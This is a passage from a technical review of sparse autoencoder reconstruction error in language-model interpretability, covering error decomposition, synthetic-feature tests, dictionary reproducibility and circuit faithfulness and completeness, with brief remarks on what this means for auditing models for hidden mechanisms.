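The missing features are those too rare for the dictionary to have learned. The dense part is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions, whether noise or some richer structure. The introduced error comes from slight inaccuracies in the directions or strengths of the features the SAE has learned. They suggested that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

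To check this, they needed activations with known contents, so they used an SAE's own reconstructions as if they were activations. They passed these through the SAE again with some latents masked to simulate missing features. They added random noise to the input to simulate the dense part, and to the output to simulate introduced error. The method separated the dense part from introduced error well on this test. Its estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise and 0.10 with the output noise. Its estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.14 with the input noise and 0.90 with the output noise.

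It failed on a different test. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions, with no noise, and masked increasing numbers of features. The nonlinear estimate should have stayed constant, but it changed. They suspect that random directions lack some structure that the SAE's directions share with real features. If so, the interpretation of the split depends on the assumption that a network's unknown features resemble the ones its SAE has found.

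Three further experiments compared the linear and nonlinear error directly. Across the 329 dictionaries, the length of the nonlinear error was noticeably harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear error, as one would expect if the nonlinear error contained fewer missing features. The other two experiments used new SAEs, one trained on each part of the error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, against 0.54 for the one trained on linear error. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability, which was measured by having a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description alone where the latent would fire.

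These gaps are small for parts that supposedly differ in kind. A new dictionary could still account for 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, with latents almost as easy to describe, so the nonlinear error evidently has structure. The original dictionary may already capture some of that structure, because n depends on x̂ and can contain the directions of latents whose strengths the encoder estimated wrongly. Some may also be new, but one dictionary at one layer isn't enough to tell.

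The remaining experiment measured how much each part of the error hurts the model's performance. Splicing in x̂ + Bx repairs the linear error and leaves the nonlinear error in place, while splicing in x̂ + n does the reverse. Each repair recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to the size of the part it restored, though restoring the linear part may have recovered slightly more than its share. The nonlinear error therefore hurts performance, and later layers do not simply filter it out. If this error stays constant as dictionaries grow, much of the damage it does may stay constant too.

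### Rival accounts of what the error contains

Rare features missing from the dictionary are the best-supported component of the error. They explain why the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, why the reduction comes from the linear part, and why the error's length is predictable. Shi and colleagues describe more direct evidence from an experiment in which Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one trained on the same activations. Adding every latent without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by about 10%. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text leave a smaller and more purely nonlinear error, so narrowing the text has a similar effect to widening the dictionary. But missing features don't readily explain why the nonlinear part stays the same size while the number of latents grows many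 times over.

Dense features are a plausible source of the error that remains when a dictionary is widened. The dictionary can use only a few latents on each token, and a latent that fires on nearly every token takes one of those places almost every time. If a network had 200 weak features active on every token, a dictionary limited to 64 active latents per token could not give each feature its own latent, however many latents it had in total. Raising the limit would reduce this error but widening the dictionary would not, which fits the data.

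Researchers have since found dense structure in trained dictionaries, mostly along the dominant direction that massive activations create. Delisle and Tan cite 2025 work by Sun and colleagues, who identified pairs of dense latents in Gemma Scope that point in opposite ways along it. Delisle and Tan found that dictionaries for ten models each spread this direction over 38 to 106 latents. When they retrained the dictionary from a different random start, these latents almost never recurred. Each latent also has a component outside the dominant direction, and these components have to cancel one another. When Delisle and Tan deleted one such latent, almost all the damage came from the loss of this cancellation.

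A dense direction can therefore create error in directions unrelated to it. Training without the dominant direction reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's added loss and also cut the error in all the other directions by 34%. In the other models that Delisle and Tan tested, it cut that error by only 1% to 5%. It is unknown whether many weaker dense features together produce a similar amount of error in those models.

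A feature may also need more than one dimension. In the July 2024 Anthropic bulletin that contained his note on dark matter, Olah pointed out that researchers were using "linear representation" for two claims. One is that each feature is a single direction. The other, which he considered deeper, is that features add together and grow stronger by scaling. A feature could satisfy the second claim and still occupy a curved manifold. For example, the days of the week might lie on a circle. If the network placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous circle rather than seven separate directions.

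A dictionary of single directions can only approximate a circle. With N evenly spaced latents, one of which fires at a time, the average squared error is about 6% of the circle's variance for N = 7 and 1.7% for N = 14, and it keeps falling roughly as 1/N². Nearly all of this error is nonlinear, because it changes direction whenever the point being represented crosses from one side of a latent to the other. Curvature can therefore account for nonlinear error, but not for a floor that remains however many latents are added, as Shi and colleagues also observe. On a smooth surface with d dimensions, however, the error falls roughly as N^(−2/d). With ten dimensions, doubling the number of latents removes only about 13% of the error, so over the range of widths that researchers can train, the error might look as if it had reached a floor.

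Work from 2026 gives strong evidence that such surfaces exist. Shi and colleagues summarise experiments in which Bhalla and colleagues applied five kinds of SAE to Llama-3.1-8B. The reconstruction of each manifold kept improving as more latents were allowed, far past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. For calendar years, most dictionaries learned some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. Gurnee and colleagues found that one model tracks a character count along a curve, which its dictionary breaks into segments. Shi and colleagues' descriptions of these results do not include the share of the total error due to manifolds, which is the figure this explanation most needs.

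More radically, networks may store some information in a form that no set of directions captures. Engels and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues, who found "onion-like" features in recurrent networks trained on synthetic tasks. Claflin (2026) argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that language model activations encode both which concepts are present and how they combine, so that "surprise" with "birthday" leaves a different trace from "surprise" with "diagnosis". Claflin trained an SAE on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's error from its latents and the products of pairs of latents.

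Together these terms reduced the error by 23%, but the products supplied only 4.5% of the correction. The rest came from a weighted sum of latents, which the SAE's own decoder also computes, so most of the gain may show only that the decoder had room for improvement. When Claflin trained everything together, the total gain rose to 41%, again mostly through linear terms. In a behavioural test, changing one learned combination altered the model's preference for formal and emotional words in a way that separate effects of formality and emotion could not explain. The statistical support was modest (p = 0.027), and Claflin had selected that combination from 7,500 because it responded strongly to the same contrast. These results are weak evidence for nonlinear encoding, and they suggest that pairwise interactions are at most a small part of the error.

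Engels and colleagues proposed that the SAE could instead be the source of the nonlinear error, in which case a better encoder should reduce it. They kept the dictionary's directions fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search that adds latents one at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining error. The FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. This is evidence against the nonlinear error coming mainly from poor choices of latents. The SAE may still contribute to it, since the learned directions may themselves be slightly wrong, which no choice of latents can fix. Some of the nonlinear error can also be traced to earlier parts of the network, because the outputs of SAEs on the preceding attention, MLP and residual-stream activations each predict between 4% and 14% of it.

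Noise is the simplest explanation of the error, and some unstructured variation is surely present. SAEs trained on random Gaussian data improve very slowly with width. Shi and colleagues report that in Gao and colleagues' comparison, doubling the number of latents cuts the error by about 3% on such data and about 16% on GPT-2 small's activations. Error from noise would therefore look much like a floor as SAEs get wider. However, leaving out noise that later layers ignore would not hurt performance, and the splicing experiment found that both parts of the error hurt performance in proportion to their size. The 41% that a new dictionary could reconstruct is also hard to explain as noise.

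These accounts are compatible with one another. Missing features very probably make up much of the linear error at the widths researchers now use. The nonlinear error has no comparably good explanation. Encoder mistakes looked like the most promising one, but the one direct attempt to remove them left the nonlinear error almost unchanged.

### Is the error worse than random?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors point in especially damaging directions. For each activation in GPT-2 small, he measured the distance between the activation and its reconstruction, then picked a random point at exactly that distance. He spliced in the reconstruction and the random point separately and compared how far each changed the model's next-token probabilities. The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ:

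KL(P‖Q) = Σ p·ln(p/q)

Here p is the original probability of a token, q is its probability after the splice, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the errors pathological. He had checked that the gap wasn't caused by the reconstructed vectors being too short, and that it persisted when he replaced only one token's activation.

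A random point is a weak baseline, though. Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, and a random change spreads evenly over all of them. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers presumably respond most to the directions that carry information. If 50 directions mattered most, a random change would put on average only 50/768, or 6.5%, of its squared length into them. An SAE is likely to make errors in directions that activations use, so its errors would do more harm than random ones even if nothing else were wrong with them.

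Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, offered a reason why random changes have so little effect. They found that real activations sit on plateaus. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the output stayed almost unchanged until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from an artificial random activation, the output began to change at once. They proposed that the network corrects errors by suppressing the small disturbances that superposition causes. Suppose each of 100 features ignores changes smaller than 0.3. A change of length 1 spread evenly over all of them moves each by only 0.1 and has no effect, but the same change concentrated on one feature moves it by 1, well above the threshold.

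Heimersheim and Mendel showed that random directions with the same statistics as real activations have much more effect than directions drawn uniformly at random, though they did not test SAE errors. They also reported that moving towards another real activation had more effect still. Later work traced much of this last difference to a flaw in the comparison. Moving from x towards another activation y adds a multiple of y − x, which removes part of x as well as adding part of y, and removing part of x does a lot of damage by itself.

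Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found this flaw and built comparisons that avoid it. They then reran Gurnee's experiment on about two million tokens. The comparisons differ in what they hold equal:

| Change of the same size as the SAE error | What it matches besides size | What a gap between it and the SAE error would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Nothing | The SAE error lies in directions that matter more than average |
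| Difference between two artificial activations with realistic statistics | The directions in which activations vary, and by how much | The SAE error does harm that these statistics can't explain |
| Difference between two real activations from unrelated text | The above, plus whatever features real activations contain | The SAE error does more harm than a random mixture of real features |

They reproduced Gurnee's gap when they compared SAE errors with changes in a random direction, but it mostly disappeared with either of the two more realistic comparisons. At layer 6, which they studied most closely, SAE errors and realistic random changes had nearly the same effect. The two realistic comparisons also barely differed from each other, which suggests that most of the original gap reflects the directions in which activations vary rather than anything specific to features.

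Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect "disappears" with the better baseline, which slightly overstates the evidence. Lee and Heimersheim found considerable variation between layers, which they did not explain, and averaged their results over tokens. Gurnee had found that the gap varied widely from token to token, with many reconstructions no worse than random and some much worse.

Claflin's 2026 experiments found the original gap in a larger model, OpenLLaMA-3B. SAE reconstructions changed its predictions about 3 times as much as random points at the same distance from the original activation, and the error-predicting network reduced this to 2.1 times. The comparison was again with random points, so the result confirms that predictions are more sensitive to SAE errors than to random ones, but it doesn't show whether SAE errors change predictions more than a realistic disturbance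 would.

Gurnee's finding therefore holds only in a weaker form. At least in the middle of GPT-2 small, SAE errors are on average about as destructive as adding part of the difference between the activations of two unrelated texts. This is more reassuring about the training method, since the errors are not unusually destructive, than about the reliability of the reconstruction, since a disturbance of this kind can change what the activation represents. The error also can't be treated as background noise of known size, which would do far less damage.

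The realistic baseline also weakens some of the evidence for SAEs. Earlier experiments had found that pushing an activation along a latent's direction changes the output more than pushing it in a random direction, which seemed to show that latents correspond to something the network uses. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this result, but when they compared latent directions with the realistic baseline instead, the latent directions had more effect in some dictionaries and less in others, depending on the type of SAE and on L0.

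The plateaus raise a different difficulty, about the part of the activation that dictionaries do explain. If an activation were only a set of active latents and their strengths, it should be possible to build a realistic one from the dictionary. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt. The synthetic activations behaved more like real ones when their latents had realistic statistics and realistic angles to one another, but even then they had no plateaus around them. Something about how latents occur together appears to affect the network, and a list of latents doesn't capture it even when the reconstruction error is small.

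## Tests where the true features are known, and why low error is not enough

The measurements so far concern the error vector, which reflects omission, meaning whatever in the activation is missing from the reconstruction. A dictionary can also misdescribe the part of the activation it does reproduce. Misdescription need not produce any error, because the reconstruction can be accurate even when its latents don't match the features the network uses.

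Someone looking for a dangerous mechanism that a dictionary has omitted might still find it by searching the error vector. But if the dictionary has misdescribed the mechanism, it is inside the reconstruction, spread over latents with unrelated labels, and the error vector may contain no trace of it.

To check whether a dictionary has found the true features, researchers need to know what those features are. They therefore use a system whose features they know, either because they built the data from chosen features or because a network must track certain information to do the task. They train a dictionary on this system in the usual way, count how many of the known features it recovers, and compare that count with how well the dictionary appears to do judging by its error score.

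### How a wrong dictionary can reach zero error

Delisle and Tan prove that perfect accuracy doesn't determine the dictionary even in a very simple case. Let the activation always lie along one direction, so that only its strength varies (a "rank-one" activation). Take the direction (1, 0) and the strength 6. Each of these three dictionaries, all with latents of length 1, rebuilds the activation exactly:

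A: 6·(1, 0) = (6, 0)

B: 5·(0.6, 0.8) + 5·(0.6, −0.8) = (3, 4) + (3, −4) = (6, 0)

C: 3.75·(0.8, 0.6) + 3.75·(0.8, −0.6) = (3, 2.25) + (3, −2.25) = (6, 0)

Any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees gives another pair, (cos θ, sin θ) and (cos θ, −sin θ), each with strength 3/cos θ, so infinitely many dictionaries have an FVU of zero. If the network uses a single feature along (1, 0), only A describes it.

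In three dimensions the pair can also tilt another way, for example to (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Each of these latents has a cosine similarity of 0.36 with each latent in B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Delisle and Tan count two latents as the same only if their similarity is at least 0.7, so by that standard these two perfect dictionaries share no latents. Tilting the pair further can bring the similarity arbitrarily close to 0.

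Deleting one of B's latents leaves (3, 4), which halves the real feature and adds 4 units in a direction where the activation was zero. This loss of cancellation caused most of the damage when Delisle and Tan deleted latents of this kind from their dictionaries.

The proof covers one isolated direction. Real activations contain many features, which may narrow the choice of dictionaries, but the dominant direction created by massive activations is close to the isolated case. TopK training does not favour A over B there, because both have zero loss as long as the limit allows two latents. A penalty on the sum of the strengths would favour A (6) over C (7.5) and B (10).

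### Board games

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of feature recovery on two language models, one trained on records of chess games and one on records of Othello games. Both models received only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, could read the positions of the pieces from their activations. This gave a list of candidate features, such as "there is a knight on f3".

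The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. Coverage measures how well the best single latent detects each candidate feature. Board reconstruction measures how much of the position one can recover from all the latents together, using only latents that indicate some fact about the board with at least 95% precision. Both use the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best results were:

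| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: board reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The comparison with random weights favours SAEs, since it shows that their latents reflect something the model had learned. The gap between the two chess scores is harder to interpret. The latents contained most of the position, but often no single latent represented a given piece on a given square. The SAE might have divided the board wrongly, or the model might work with configurations of pieces, in which case the researchers' list was wrong. We can't tell which is true by using a probe, because it shows only that information is present, not how the network divides it.

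The study also found that SAEs with 8,192 latents recovered more of the board than those with 4,096, even though both sizes scored equally well on the usual metrics, L0 and loss recovered.

### Synthetic activations

Researchers know the true features when they construct the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the truth more closely than anyone could with a real model. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they tested BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of tokens, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own.

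In one version of the test, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

The other version imitated the long tail of real data, with features that fired on anywhere from one in 16 activations to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7–9%. It is therefore correct that an SAE can explain 71% of the variance while recovering 9% of the features, but this does not hold for TopK.

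Much of the second result comes from missing rare features. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features produce nearly 60% of all firings and the rarest half produce less than 1%, so missing the rarest half barely changes the FVU.

Rarity can't explain the misdescription that occurs when all features are equally common. There are so many latents for so few dimensions that almost any set of directions would give low error. The best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given activation, so it accounts for about 12% of the activation's squared length. Repeating this search on the remainder, for 20 steps in total, would leave roughly 0.88²⁰, or 8%, of the squared length unexplained, even if none of the directions were true features.

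This crowding may make the test unrealistically hard. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less crowded test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A feature's cosine similarity to its closest neighbour averages 0.15, compared with somewhat over 0.35 for random directions as crowded as those of Korznikov and colleagues. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would be about as crowded as the features in *SynthSAEBench*. They also made some features fire together and specific features depend on general ones, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". They used only 4,096 latents because they expect real dictionaries to have fewer latents than there are features.

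None of their SAEs recovered the features fully. Matryoshka SAEs came closest, despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, gave the best reconstruction, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because its flexible search exploited accidental overlaps between features. The small drop in FVU that Engels and colleagues got from a similar search may therefore not mean that the search chose better latents.

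The best SAE's latents detected their features with an F1 of about 0.88, against 0.974 for linear probes. The comparison is uneven because probes use labelled examples, but it shows that the information was there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs are limited by their design and training, not by the assumption that features are directions. Their data support the narrower claim that SAEs fail even when that assumption is true. Synthetic data can't show whether the assumption is true of language models. They acknowledge this limit, and add that nobody knows how many features the synthetic data should include or how strongly to correlate them.

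Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. At an L0 of 20, TopK did best, explaining 90% of the variance, with an average similarity of 0.64 between true features and their closest latents. Matryoshka did worst, with 77% and 0.31. In this run, the designs that reconstructed better also recovered the true features better, so explained variance was useful for ranking them. The two teams used different training settings and recovery scores, and it is unclear which explains the disagreement.

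### Partly random dictionaries on real activations

For real networks, Korznikov and colleagues used a control instead of known features. They trained SAEs with some of the learning disabled and checked whether the standard scores got worse. Most of the tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents. The Frozen Decoder baseline keeps every latent's direction at a random starting value. The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction change, but keeps its cosine similarity with the starting value at 0.8 or above. The Frozen Encoder fixes the directions that determine when each latent fires, and learns the thresholds and the decoder.

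They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on three tasks besides reconstruction:

- Interpretability: a language model's description of a latent should predict where it fires. The best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90.
- Sparse probing: a classifier detects a concept, such as sentiment or programming language, from a single latent. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72.
- Causal editing: swapping latents should change one fact about, say, Paris (its country) without changing others (the language people speak there). The scores were 0.73 and 0.72.

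These pairs use whichever baseline did best on each task, and no single baseline did well on all of them. The table shows the results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
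| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is somewhat generous. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But some of those comparisons involved versions of the baselines that did very badly, and the gaps to the best versions were usually small. One score dropped only from 0.72 to 0.69 when every direction was random, so it can't be used to establish that the directions are right. TopK did very well on synthetic data but had no such advantage here.

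A defender of SAEs can reply that all three baselines still learn a lot. The Frozen Decoder has a fully trained encoder, which determines when each latent fires. The interpretability and probing tests depend only on when latents fire, so the Frozen Decoder's good scores on them may reflect real learning.

The Soft-Frozen limit is also loose, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a latent to turn by up to 37 degrees. If r is the latent's starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to r, the latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a Soft-Frozen latent has practically no chance of aligning fully with a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for editing. The scores fit this explanation, since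 the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 when they tightened the limit to 0.95, and to about 0.56 when they fixed the directions completely.

The Frozen Encoder is the closest to a test of pure chance. About 30% of its latents still scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. Activations do contain concepts, so among tens of thousands of random readings of an activation, some will correlate with a concept by luck.

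Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They did not test transcoders, for which the gaps might be larger or smaller. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also examines evaluation methods, using synthetic data to compare trained SAEs with deliberately damaged ones and with an "oracle" that returns the true features. According to Delisle and Tan, it found that several benchmark scores were noisy or did not track how well an SAE had recovered the features.

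### Agreement between training runs

Training the dictionary again from a different random start is another check that needs no known features. If two dictionaries fit equally well but contain different latents, they can't both be the list of features the network uses. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose, who found that only about 30% of latents recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B. In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, between 47% and 66% recurred.

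The latents that seemed most important were the least likely to recur in another run. In GPT-2 small, Delisle and Tan picked the 50 latents whose deletion did the most harm. On average, 47 of them had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Most were fragments of the dominant direction, like the latents in dictionary B. Adding a penalty on the sum of the strengths raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6% to 95%. The FVU outside the dominant direction barely changed, from 0.1394 to 0.1387, so this error score could not be used to detect the improvement in reproducibility.

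Latents that reproduce across training runs can still be wrong. With the penalty, the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to about 1,300, and the runs agreed on most of them. The two-dimensional example would suggest that the SAEs would instead settle on one latent for that direction. A preference built into the training method can produce agreement whether or not it matches the network's structure. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the same directions on every run, but they generally mix many features. Disagreement between runs is therefore good evidence that the latents misdescribe the network, but agreement is only weak evidence that they don't.

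Some of the disagreement between separately trained dictionaries comes from stopping training too early. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning found that reconstruction settles long before the dictionaries agree. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes, ending at an average best-match similarity of 0.73. That is 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries, which is itself well above zero because each latent is compared with its closest match in a whole dictionary. In Pythia-410M, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level given enough training. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports cases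 where reconstruction looked finished while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random level.

Korznikov and colleagues saw something similar within a single run. After 5% of its training, one of their SAEs explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its latents still pointed close to their initial directions. A researcher who relied on the loss would therefore stop training too soon.

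Longer training doesn't resolve every disagreement, and a single agreement score can be as misleading as a single error score. The second conference paper found that agreement about when latents fire, and about what they do, lagged behind agreement about their directions. Liu also found that restarting latents that had stopped firing raised agreement to 0.888 early in training, but agreement then fell below the level reached without restarts.

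Different training methods may make dictionaries more consistent from run to run. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents a form of sparse coding whose dictionaries for CLIP, a model of images and text, fall into more consistent clusters across runs. Some conclusions may also hold even when individual latents are unstable. Delisle and Tan cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by groups of latents largely recur even where individual latents don't. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, reports an average similarity of only about 0.35 between SAEs trained from different starting points, but its measure of how causal effects are localised stayed stable when the networks were retrained. These results are more useful for finding roughly where a computation happens than for supporting a claim about one named latent.

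The most direct theoretical defence is *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). It proves that a dictionary smaller than the number of features can still recover the most common ones if the data are "regular", as the paper defines it. A feature is common enough if its prevalence exceeds, by a constant factor, the combined prevalence of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. The same features should then reappear in dictionaries of different sizes. The result fits the synthetic tests, where the SAEs recovered mostly frequent features.

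The condition is harder to meet when there are many rare features. Suppose prevalence is the share of tokens on which a feature fires, the constant is 1, and a dictionary leaves out 1,000 features that each fire on one token in a million. Their combined prevalence is 0.001, so the theorem covers only features that fire on more than one token in a thousand. If the dictionary leaves out a million such features, their combined prevalence is 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees that any feature will be recovered.

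## Circuit studies: error nodes and missing mechanisms

Even a dictionary with the right features does not explain the mechanisms by which the network uses them, and a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal" is about mechanisms. In circuit studies, researchers test explanations of mechanisms by proposing which parts of a network produce a behaviour, disabling the other parts, and checking whether the behaviour survives. A circuit can pass this test and still leave out a mechanism that the network can use.

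### Faithful circuits that leave out a backup

Later studies adapted the circuit scores that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) devised in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is the name that appears only once, "Mary". They measured the model's preference for the right name as its logit minus the wrong name's logit, where logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

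Their circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. To run the circuit alone, the team replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar but carry no information about which name should come next. The team left the MLPs in place, and the model could not do the task without them, so the circuit covers only the attention heads' part of the computation.

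If F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit, then

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

A small gap means the circuit does the task about as well as the model. Here the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But when the team disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, including some that had done little of it before. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned these backups because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, but they didn't test this.

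A network with two branches shows why faithfulness can't detect such a backup. Suppose branches A and B can each do a task alone, and the output is 1 if either of them fires. A researcher finds only A and proposes it as the circuit:

| Part removed | Full network's output | Proposed circuit's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Branch A | 1 (from B) | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the faithfulness test, which the circuit passes perfectly. If the task were something harmful, an auditor who disabled A would find that the network still did it. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the gap to stay small whatever one removes from the circuit:

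incompleteness for K = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, for every subset K of C

The second row of the table is the case K = A, where the proposed circuit fails as badly as it can.

Checking every subset is impractical, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function, and found only small gaps. When they searched for the subsets with the largest gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. They had no interpretation for most of these subsets. They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it scored at least as well as the full circuit on that measure, but even random subsets showed that it was incomplete.

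A circuit can get a bad completeness score even when nothing is missing from it. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* points out that this can happen because completeness includes faithfulness as the case where K is empty. In one of the paper's examples, one node does the task alone while two others output +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit with the useful node and only the +1 node counts as incomplete, and deleting the +1 node makes it complete. The paper also considers it debatable whether a circuit should have to include backups that are normally dormant. Perhaps a circuit that describes ordinary behaviour needn't include them, but one used to support a safety claim should include any backup that could plausibly be activated.

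Both scores also apply only to the inputs used in the test. Guided by their circuit, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary a second time, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. But they did not fully understand how the heads behaved on the new sentences.

### What happens when researchers remove the error nodes

Attention heads are parts of the network itself, so a circuit made of them has no reconstruction error. But heads are often polysemantic. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents instead. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at each layer of Pythia-70M. At each site, the activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error vector, so they could treat every latent as a node and every error vector as an "error node" without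 changing the network's computation.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that follows should be "does". To measure how much a node matters, they compared pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They took the node's value from one sentence, put it into the other, and measured the change in the model's preference between the two verb forms. With so many nodes, they estimated most effects from slopes. If the preference rises by 0.5 for each unit of a latent's strength, and the latent is at 0 in one sentence and 3 in the other, its estimated effect is 1.5. Nodes with large effects go into the circuit. They then scored the circuit with a rescaled form of faithfulness:

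faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the preference for one verb form, and ∅ is the network with every node set to its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because an error node holds a whole vector (512 numbers in this model) and a neuron holds one number. They therefore scored the circuits again after removing error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely reduced performance, which stayed limited however many latents the circuit included. Removing only the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B for the final version of the paper.

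The errors accounted for only 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations, but the behaviour depended on them. The difference between sites is probably due to how much passes through each one. An error in an MLP's output affects only one contribution to the residual stream, while an error in the stream affects everything the earlier layers have computed. Some of the damage may come from how researchers choose the nodes. *RelP* (2025) repeated the experiment with a different way of estimating effects and got more faithful circuits after removing the attention and MLP error nodes, even though the dictionaries were equally incomplete.

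The role of residual-stream errors is less clear. *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?* reports that removing these errors destroyed Gemma 2 2B's performance on subject-verb agreement, and that restoring a narrow group of SAE latents in the middle-to-late layers fully recovered it. The errors therefore seem to matter here mainly through their effect on latents that the dictionaries already contain. The post suggests that the errors may hold intermediate stages of features that the network builds up over several layers. The planned test of this idea required a dictionary spanning several layers, and the project stalled while that dictionary was being trained. Alternatively, removing the errors may simply distort the stream enough to make later latents misfire.

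A more reassuring result comes from Marks and colleagues, who define completeness as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, so the ideal score is 0. Removing a few latents from the circuit eliminated the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, even with every error node still in place. The errors and the remaining latents therefore could not perform this task on their own. This directly tests whether a behaviour can survive in the error, but subject-verb agreement is simple and occurs constantly in ordinary text.

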